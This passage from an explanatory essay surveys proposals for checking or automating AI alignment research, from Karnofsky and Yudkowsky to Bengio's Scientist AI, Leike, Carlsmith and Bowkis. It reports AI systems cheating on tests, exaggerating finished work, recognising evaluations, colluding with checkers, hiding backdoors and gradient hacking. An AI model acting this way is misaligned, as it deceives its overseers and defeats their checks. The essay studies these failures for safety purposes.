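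Karnofsky replied in the comments by proposing a procedure. The program would compute a policy, print it with a fixed algorithm that pursues no goal, and answer questions about its effects in the same way. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means. He preferred this to developing a theory of safe AI before any powerful AI existed, because people could learn from experiments.

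He had in mind a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensor readings using a huge collection of programs, and nobody knows what any part of those programs represents in the outside world. A fixed printing algorithm would have no obvious way to turn them into a readable account of what the policy would do.

Reading the plan is a good safeguard for a driver, who knows the area, can turn back, and loses ten minutes if the route is bad, but a poor one for somebody holding a DNA sequence. Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely how much human approval adds. Language models have since weakened Karnofsky's case, because the summary no longer comes from a fixed algorithm. The same network produces the plan and the summary, so training on human approval affects both.

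### Checkable and sufficient

Ten years later, Yudkowsky made a more general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He argues that no output of such an AI is both checkable by people and sufficient, once they have checked it, to make the world safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody has to carry out a pivotal act, and a weak, safe system can't do it.
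2. People can't do it unaided either, so the AI's plan must use knowledge that they lack.
3. To approve the plan safely, people would have to foresee its consequences in a world they only partly understand. They would also have to consider options that the AI examined and they never thought of.
4. The AI may be choosing its output to deceive them. People couldn't guarantee the safety of a plan even from a hostile human as clever as they are.

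He compares the situation to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with the complete and correct design, they wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the cooling depends on physical laws they don't know.

The weak point is the inference that people who don't know how to do something can't check it either. Yudkowsky's own reply to Karnofsky contains a counterexample, the Rubik's cube. Researchers needed about thirty years to establish that some positions require twenty moves and to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most twenty. Yet anyone can check a twenty-move solution by turning the cube.

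But turning a cube has no side effects. The thirteenth-century buyer could build the air conditioner and feel it cool the room, but he couldn't tell whether the fluid inside was poisonous. People can often check easily that an output does what they asked for, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky's claim is strongest for plans where people need to know both before they can safely try anything.

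Paul Christiano, who then led the alignment organisation ARC, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He bases this on practical experience and gives no detailed argument.

He also rejects the idea that a single output must be enough. AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. He expects early systems to do large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, at first with many people involved. If so, reviewers could check many intermediate results instead of having to accept or reject one plan as a whole.

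Christiano expects AI to be better at research than at manipulating people, mainly because developers will train and equip it for research. He also suggests training AI systems to raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems would collude instead. For example, the AI that designs a machine might promise a share of the gains to the AI that checks the design. Christiano answers that training can select for systems that compete well at finding faults, so the scheme needn't rely on the systems' incentives. Neither had evidence from systems of the kind they were discussing.

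Christiano concedes several points that narrow the disagreement. He accepts that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways that people couldn't recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions have no effects that people can recognise for many years. He also agrees that people can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that they will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. This limits what he can conclude from his experience of other fields. An engineer can usually check a new engine more easily than design one because a bad engine fails on the test bench, but an AI model with a hidden fault might still sell well.

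### The buyer's problem

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the AI being superhuman or deceptive. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position.

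A client who doesn't understand the subject may ask for the wrong thing, misunderstand the answer, or choose the wrong expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham's observation that a company without taste can't hire a good designer because it can't recognise one. Training an AI on human feedback has the same problem, because people who can't tell expert work on alignment from plausible imitation will reward both. Trying again doesn't help if the client can't see that the work has failed.

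Wentworth illustrates the misunderstanding with someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model predicts what text would normally follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so they can trust its answer. Nobody has lied, but the answer had nothing to do with the action's actual effects. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

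Wentworth thinks better interfaces would help a little. He recalls a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots sometimes retracted the wheels while landing. Engineers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on one lever. But they knew which mistake they were preventing, and someone designing an interface for alignment research would need similar knowledge. Wentworth therefore mainly advises people who plan to use AI for this research to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial understanding would make them better clients.

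A reviewer of the post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, public argument wouldn't work at all, and somebody who had solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than somebody who hadn't. People also buy legal advice and medical care that they couldn't produce themselves, but patients rely on licences, second opinions and the records of earlier patients, all of which depend on other people having judged the work. Nobody has a record of successfully aligning AI much more intelligent than people. The reviewer still agrees with Wentworth that a reckless laboratory could ask its AI about safety and then follow the reckless plan it suggests.

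### A proof, a program and a safety argument

How much easier checking is than producing depends on the kind of work. A formal proof that a file-transfer program never sends a user's password over the network can be much easier to check than to find. If finding it involves 1,000 choices between two options, there may be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search, a number with 302 digits, but a checker only has to go through the finished proof once. This holds even if the author is hostile, so mathematicians can accept a machine-checked proof from an AI they don't trust, including those of OpenAI's 2026 proofs that a proof assistant has checked.

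A checked proof doesn't show that the theorem is the one people needed. A program proved never to send the password could still save it in a file that every user of the computer can read. Yudkowsky made this point to Karnofsky in 2012, when he wrote that safety depends less on the proof than on "proving the right thing". Someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof if the statement is short and its terms have settled meanings. "This program never sends the password" is far easier to formalise than "this AI is safe".

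Tests give weaker assurance than proofs. Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates the interest on a loan from two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. Trying all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years, but a tester can try 3,000 at random. If the program failed on one input in a thousand, it would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that ordinary faults are rare. Testing this way is much less work than writing a complicated program, and Christiano's experience of research and development applies well here.

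But an author who wants to hide a fault can make the program misbehave on just one chosen input, and those 3,000 tests would have less than one chance in a quadrillion of catching it. The tester would then need to read the code, and hiding a fault may be easier than finding it. She can reduce the author's advantage by refusing code that is hard to read or by demanding a formal proof with it. Evan Hubinger, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, notes that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. He adds that people may still be able to check something about how a particular program works that guarantees the behaviour they want. The interest program can be written to allow such a check, but nobody yet knows how to make one possible for a large neural network.

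Suppose an AI delivers a new training method with a thirty-page argument that the method will stop the laboratory's next model from deceiving people. A reader can rerun the experiments on existing models and check any formal lemmas with a proof assistant, but she can't test whether the method will still work on a more capable model that doesn't exist yet. Even after the laboratory builds that model, good behaviour in tests could mean either that the method worked or that the model recognised the tests. Hubinger argues that people can't verify a finished model's safety without access to its training process, however good their tools for inspecting the model, because a deceptive model could use cryptography to hide its deception.

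Checking may still be easier than producing here, in that an expert might need only an afternoon to find a fatal flaw in an argument that took a year to develop. But finding no flaw proves little unless she knows most of the ways such a method can fail, and if she knew that, she would be well on the way to designing a method herself. AI critics could suggest more possible flaws, but if they found none, she would have to decide how far to trust them. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have the better case about this kind of work, and a laboratory would rely on it when deciding whether to train the model.

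*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. This would avoid much of the problem if the checkable research helps enough with the conceptual work. Bob thought a perfect source of checked proofs would have advanced his field by a month at most. Experiments might help more. For example, if they produced a reliable way to detect deception inside a model, the laboratory could test a claim that it otherwise has to judge from thirty pages of argument.

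## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

A chatbot that stops flattering people in tests may have lost the habit or learned to recognise tests. If a laboratory asks an automated researcher which of these happened, it will get an argument that it has to judge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would instead give a probability for each explanation and suggest an experiment to tell them apart. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

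Bengio and his co-authors think current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one that learns from rewards may find unintended ways to get them. Scientist AI would learn only to explain what it observes.

### Theories and probabilities

The first of its two parts, the world model, generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. It weights each theory by how well the theory explains the data and how short it is, with each extra bit in the theory's description halving the weight.

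The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is right. It averages over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one is three bits longer and so has an eighth of the weight. The shorter theory gives a proposed action a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and the longer one gives it 50 percent. The machine should output 8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. A system that kept only the shorter theory would output 1 percent.

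Computing exact averages over all possible theories would take far too long, so the network learns to approximate them from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many invented games as its computers allow. They therefore expect more computing power to make Scientist AI more accurate, but fear that it makes today's systems more deceptive.

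Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs intelligence, a means of acting and goals to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could act only by reporting probabilities, and it would have no goals. By a goal they mean a preference for one outcome over another. A program that learns to estimate how likely a scan is to show cancer has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers counted errors on one type of scan twice as heavily as errors on others.

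The data and the weighting also determine a single correct probability for each question, so the system can't choose an answer based on the effects it would have. Self-contradictory questions have no correct probability, so the system is designed to reject them. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan over many answers.

### Choosing an experiment

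Suppose the system considers the two explanations of the chatbot's behaviour equally likely. Repeating the usual test wouldn't help decide between them, because the chatbot should pass either way. A better experiment would disguise the test as conversations with ordinary users. The chatbot has a 90 percent chance of passing if training really removed the flattery, and a 20 percent chance if it only learned to recognise tests, since it might recognise this one too.

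A pass would raise the probability that the flattery is gone from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent, and a failure would lower it to 11 percent. On average, this experiment supplies 0.40 bits of the one bit of information needed to choose between two equally likely theories, while the usual test supplies none.

Scientist AI would use another network to propose experiments with a high expected gain. To train this network, the system would generate an experiment, pick a theory and simulate what would happen if that theory were true. People would then run the best experiments and add the results to the data. Unlike the proof box, the system would generate theories and experiments itself, but it would need a wider output channel.

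The laboratory would receive a list of experiments and the probabilities behind them. A sceptical researcher could start with the 20 percent figure, because the value of the disguised test depends on it. If the disguise is poor and the true figure is 80 percent, a pass would raise the probability only to 53 percent. She could ask why the system gave 20 percent, receive supporting statements with their own probabilities, and question those in turn. A persuasive paper could hide the same assumption in a sentence about how realistic the conversations were.

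She could also check the system's record. If it had given a probability of 80 percent to a thousand claims that people later tested, about 800 should have turned out true. But a good record on testable claims is weak evidence about claims nobody can test yet, such as how a future model will behave.

The probabilities also cover only the theories the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with nothing but an altimeter, and accept that it may miss some theories. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. In the chatbot example, the program that scores the conversations might be unable to detect subtle flattery. If none of the theories accounts for this, 82 percent will be too high.

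The second use they foresee is as a guardrail that estimates the danger of another AI's proposed action. Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to delete customer data, and the agent proposes deleting some old log files. Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of the rule, estimate the probability that the deletion breaks the rule under at least one of them, and block the deletion if that probability is too high. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

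The third use is research into whether and how people can build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues don't want to entrust this work to an ordinary AI agent, because it might propose code with a back door that nobody can find.

### Asking what to do next

A user could turn this predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, having a program carry out each answer, and adding the result to the next question. The whole arrangement would then have goals and memory, even though the predictor would still have neither. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They also concede that a plan for reaching a harmless goal could include dangerous intermediate steps, even if nobody ever rewarded the system for reaching goals.

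They reply that another copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too risky. But someone who wants an unrestricted agent could switch the check off. So they also call for tight security, laws and international treaties, and say technical solutions alone won't be enough.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts any agency the system needs into ordinary code around the predictor. People can inspect that code, which is an advantage over a goal hidden inside a neural network. But research is a loop of choosing an experiment, running it and using the result to choose the next, and a laboratory in a hurry will want to automate the whole loop. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio recognises this pressure and that most leading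 laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents.

### True, or only said

A system that learns from human writing might report what people would say instead of what is true. If its training data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", that shows only that somebody wrote it.

Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a certain author wrote the sentence on a certain date. The system would have to consider the sentence's truth as one possible cause of that record, alongside others such as the author's interests. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Users could then ask for the probability that the sentence is true, separately from the probability that someone would write it.

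Bengio and his co-authors expect this to work because a single fact can explain many records. If hundreds of newspapers report that a bridge has collapsed, the simplest explanation is that it has. But this reasoning is weaker when many people make the same mistake. If most alignment researchers wrongly trusted some method, their papers could be explained about equally well by the method working or by researchers believing that it works, and there might be few measurements to show which is true.

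Bengio and colleagues treat success outside well-measured fields as an assumption that needs testing. They accept that the network could contain knowledge it never expresses in words. They argue that a hidden aim would still have to appear in the system's explanations or in a pattern of wrong answers, and they try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern.

### Aims that nobody rewarded

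In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave a simpler reason to doubt that hidden aims would develop. An aim would make a theory longer, and ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. But this penalty applies to the theories the system writes down, and an aim could also form inside the neural network that evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues thought this unlikely too, because a network with limited computing power would make worse predictions if it used some of that power for scheming.

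The 2026 argument starts with the rule that nothing caused by a predictor's answers may influence which predictor training produces. Developers can't reward a predictor for good outcomes, or keep whichever version made the fewest errors after release. Suppose one predictor's forecasts push some quantity towards +5, and its mirror image's forecasts push it towards −5. If the two outcomes are otherwise symmetrical, training must treat both predictors alike. The rule gives no such protection against a predictor that pushes the quantity towards 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image.

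Bengio and colleagues then group all the predictors that training might produce into bands, according to how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. They prove that:

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a hundred million, the theorem only guarantees that the chance is at most one in ten.

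The proof takes only a few lines given an assumed limit on C, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. In practice, neither can be computed directly. To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where seriously harming 100 people would take 100 wrong approvals per person, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

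The number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that had learned to treat affectionate messages as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and the share of such predictors might be closer to one in a hundred. An appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalises the errors that make them dangerous. Researchers could test how common they are by training many predictors and searching a band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

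The theorem is also less useful for research than for guardrails. It applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A guardrail approves thousands of small actions, so a disaster might well require a long series of errors. But if a laboratory asks whether its next model is safe to release, a single mistake caused by too little data or computing power could lead to disaster.

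Even correct answers could be dangerous in combination. If a thousand answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 0.1%, and the effects compounded, the odds would be about 2.7 times as high. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk low. They also measure harm by the probabilities that the data supports, so their measure misses any danger that the data doesn't reveal.

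### Results and intentions

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. TRT World reports that it started with $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million. He planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In January 2026 Infobae quoted him as very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. He attributed his confidence to a new line of work.

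That work's main published result is mathematical. Besides the bound, Bengio and colleagues prove that a perfect version of the predictor would satisfy their condition of indifference to consequences. They specify what the program that labels the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that a predictor anyone could afford to train would be accurate enough to be useful.

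Some of the components have experimental support. Earlier researchers had trained neural networks to generate causal theories with approximately the right probabilities, but only short theories in narrow fields. Bengio and colleagues also cite, as a possible sign that models can detect when they are being trained, a 2026 experiment by a group including Bengio. In it, language models recognised noise that the experimenters had added to their internal activity. This result adds to the worry about existing models but doesn't test Scientist AI.

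In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA. LawZero intends to use them to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The press release says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

The short-term plan from 2025 was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, which could show whether the method gives reliable probabilities. But the argument that Scientist AI has no aims depends on training the predictor from scratch, so it wouldn't fully apply to a model that had already learned to imitate people.

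## The plan to automate alignment research, and how it could mislead without deceit

Scientist AI would require training a new kind of system from scratch. Another leading plan uses existing kinds of AI agents to do alignment research and relies on people to judge what they produce. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described this plan in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

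Such a system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It also wouldn't need the open internet or contact with the physical world, so it could be nearly as confined as an oracle. Leike relied on the system's readers to recognise good work, since he found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one. He asked how good the best of 100 ideas from a future model would be, and then the best of 1,000,000. He added that if people couldn't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they wouldn't adopt one from a human researcher either.

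A commenter objected that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also favours ones that mislead the reviewer. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is excellent, and one in 1,000 has a hidden flaw but looks just as good. A batch of a million then contains about 100 excellent ideas and 1,000 flawed ones that look excellent. A reviewer who can't tell them apart will pick a flawed one about 91 percent of the time, and generating more ideas won't improve those odds.

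OpenAI took up the plan in 2023 with its Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team meant to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. The commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* praised the commitment but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. OpenAI has since disbanded the team. According to a 2024 TIME profile reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Leike accused the company of failing to provide the computing power his team needed. He left for Anthropic, where he continued the work.

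### What people can test, and what they can only argue about

Carlsmith's 2025 essay defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one that uses only human researchers and one that builds an alignment MVP first. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, which is no harder, and then use its help. The MVP route might also work where the human-only route fails. Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at this, but he sees three main ways to fail.

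- **Evaluation.** People may be unable to tell good research from bad. The AI might play to its reviewers' biases or cheat on a test, or the reviewers might simply not know what to make of its work.
- **Scheming.** The AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best work.
- **Resources.** Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A company might also invest too little money, staff or computing power, or run out of time because AI is speeding up the development of more powerful systems.

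Carlsmith admits he has no sophisticated answer to the shortage of resources. He says companies have to do the work and slow the development of more capable AI enough to leave time for it.

He is more hopeful about scheming. An AI that carries out one short research task after another may not need long-term goals, so it may never start to scheme. If it does, researchers might detect the scheming and train it out. As a last resort, they could use a scheming AI for work they can check thoroughly, while blocking its other opportunities to do harm. He finds this frightening and would do it only to produce the research needed to stop relying on schemers.

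Most of the essay concerns evaluation. Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts he could invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of human research also know a good deal about their colleagues, including that most of them are trying to get things right. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to do so, so they must examine its work more closely.

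How well people can judge research depends on what kind it is. Research is easiest to judge when it improves a number, such as a model's benchmark score. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can keep correcting their judgments using new experiments and mathematics. Much alignment research is of this kind, and he calls that part empirical. He expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, with the advantage that experiments on AI models run at computer speed.

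Conceptual research consists of claims that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about them. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and people have a poor record of agreeing on either. Carlsmith defines the category by how people can check the work, not by how much thought it takes to produce. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test it. In alignment research, the category includes proposals for systems nobody can build yet and accounts of how such systems might go wrong.

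Carlsmith expects that people will need conceptual research to build a safe superintelligence, but probably not major new conceptual advances to build an alignment MVP. If so, they could automate empirical research first and use it to improve their methods for judging conceptual research. For example, they could slip subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to catch them. They could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce its recent results with help from an AI that has never seen them.

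These experiments would show which kinds of assistance help when somebody already knows the right answer, but people would still have to judge whether the same assistance works when nobody knows it. Carlsmith also accepts that even an alignment MVP needs a safety case (an argument that it is safe to use), and that combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk is partly conceptual work.

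### How each agent helps to judge the next

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as one in which each AI agent helps to align a more capable one. Agent N and a group of human researchers study how to align agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely agent N+1 is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory deploys agent N+1, which then helps to assess agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues think the estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI tries to deceive anyone.

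The series has to begin with an agent that isn't scheming. The hope is that each later agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the existing workforce can always do the research needed to align it. Since agent N+1 will do research too, the assessment that justifies moving to it must cover both its risk of scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess agent N+2.

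Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail while the laboratory believes, because of a large and impressive body of research, that it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The initial agent might be scheming after all and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case the laboratory would at least know that it had failed.

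### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Their argument uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether it has been done correctly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack these criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

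Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write a rule for recognising one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because more judges of the same kind will repeat the mistake.

Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. To make a model better at mathematics, they can test it on problems and adjust its training. But to learn whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, they can't simply give it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer from the results about the model they are worried about.

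While automation is at an early stage, people make most of these judgements. They set the targets and decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment and whether a model has become safer or only better at the test. Later, agents would invent the research programmes and the measures of success, and would write more and more of the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reading the results of a grant. By then, a flaw in one agent's measure would spread to every method that other agents had developed to score well on it.

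### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make fuzzy judgements badly too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors could be harder to find.

1. **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that judges miss. Human researchers also want approval, but nothing shapes them so thoroughly to get it.
2. **Alien mistakes.** Agents can go wrong in ways that wouldn't occur to a person, as when one gives away the purpose of a test in a file name. Models can also recognise an author from slight clues in a text, so a test written by an AI might reveal itself in ways that no reviewer would think to check.
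3. **Correlated research.** Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Different human research groups are more varied.
4. **Volume.** Agents can produce far more papers than people can. Reviewers have to hurry, and the final assessment rests on more evidence, with more hidden connections between its parts.
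5. **Arguments that people can't follow.** A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read.

People could reduce several of these problems. Alien mistakes should become more familiar with experience, since reviewers who had seen a file name ruin a test would check file names afterwards. A laboratory could also ask its agents for fewer papers. Correlation is harder to fix, because the laboratory would need agents that really think differently, and companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

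Plenty of evidence already shows that agents produce faulty work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience, AI systems exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks.

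There is less evidence that such faults escape careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing this directly by giving safety researchers faulty AI output, without telling them it is faulty, and seeing whether they notice. Researchers who missed simple flaws could not be expected to find complicated ones. But its author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work as designed.

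### Ten papers that agree

Errors can arise within a single paper or when someone combines several. Bowkis and colleagues call these output-level and aggregation-level failures. To illustrate the second kind, they imagine ten papers, each with evidence that agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. People who treat the papers as independent would find the evidence overwhelming, but all ten could be misleading if the theory is wrong.

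Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Before reading any papers, the laboratory puts the chance that agent N+1 is scheming at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper finds "safe" with probability 0.9 if the agent is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. A "safe" finding is therefore three times as likely if the agent is safe, so it divides the odds of scheming by three.

If the papers are independent, ten "safe" findings divide the odds of scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds fall to about 1 in 236,000, or 0.0004 percent.

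Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case every paper finds "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance of getting ten "safe" findings is then:

if the agent is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

if it is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

Ten "safe" findings are now only about ten times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. They lower the odds of scheming from 1:4 to about 1:40, which is still a 2.4 percent chance. That is nearly 6,000 times the chance calculated by treating the findings as independent.

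| Number of "safe" findings | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared theory may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

After five papers, further agreement hardly helps. Ten thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave the chance of scheming at 2.4 percent, because none of them would be useful evidence if the theory were false. Work on the theory itself would help much more. If it reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.25 percent with the same ten papers.

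A laboratory willing to deploy at any risk below 1 percent would go ahead on the calculation that assumes independence and wait on the other. Yet a reviewer could check all ten papers and find nothing to correct, since each result follows from the theory and each paper may openly state that it assumes the theory. The mistake is in multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent. Small risks also add up over a series of agents. If a laboratory accepted a separate 2.4 percent risk for each of ten agents, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 22 percent.

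The example is easier than a real assessment because it has a single shared assumption, which someone has noticed and given a probability. Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others come from the reviewers, who may all share a bias, or from the training of the agents that wrote the papers. Some appear only in larger groups, so any two of three papers can look independent even though all three together are not.

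The connections can also change. Some researchers worry that an advanced model could learn gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training to control what it learns. If forty papers on agent N+1 reasonably assume that it can't do this, and it later learns how, all forty would fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest recording how pieces of evidence depend on each other, using methods from engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems. These methods would have prevented the mistake with the ten papers, but they help less with dependences that nobody has thought of.

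### When trial and error fails

According to Bowkis and colleagues, physics progressed because people could keep testing ideas and discarding those that failed, even though individual physicists were often wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, for which they had little evidence. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. This process of testing and discarding works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

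Belief in the aether did little damage, but an error in a safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous agent. Carlsmith contrasts such errors with mistakes in research on making AI more capable, where a mistake ruins a training run and the company tries again. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do the fuzzy parts of alignment research reliably from the start.

In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike predicts a more forgiving process, in which automated researchers emerge through many small improvements to existing models and people can adapt their safeguards as they go. Developers have already corrected some faults in current systems this way. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that misbehaviour in these systems is often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that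 work on them may not work on systems that do neither.

The disagreement is therefore about how gradually the danger grows. If each agent fails in much the same way as the last, only a little more cleverly, people can learn from many harmless failures before a serious one. But if some agent can hide its failures from everyone who studies it, people will stop seeing harmless failures, and the research will appear to have succeeded.

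### Training agents for work that nobody can grade

Developers can't solve the problem by training agents directly on human feedback, because that feedback is unreliable on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives.

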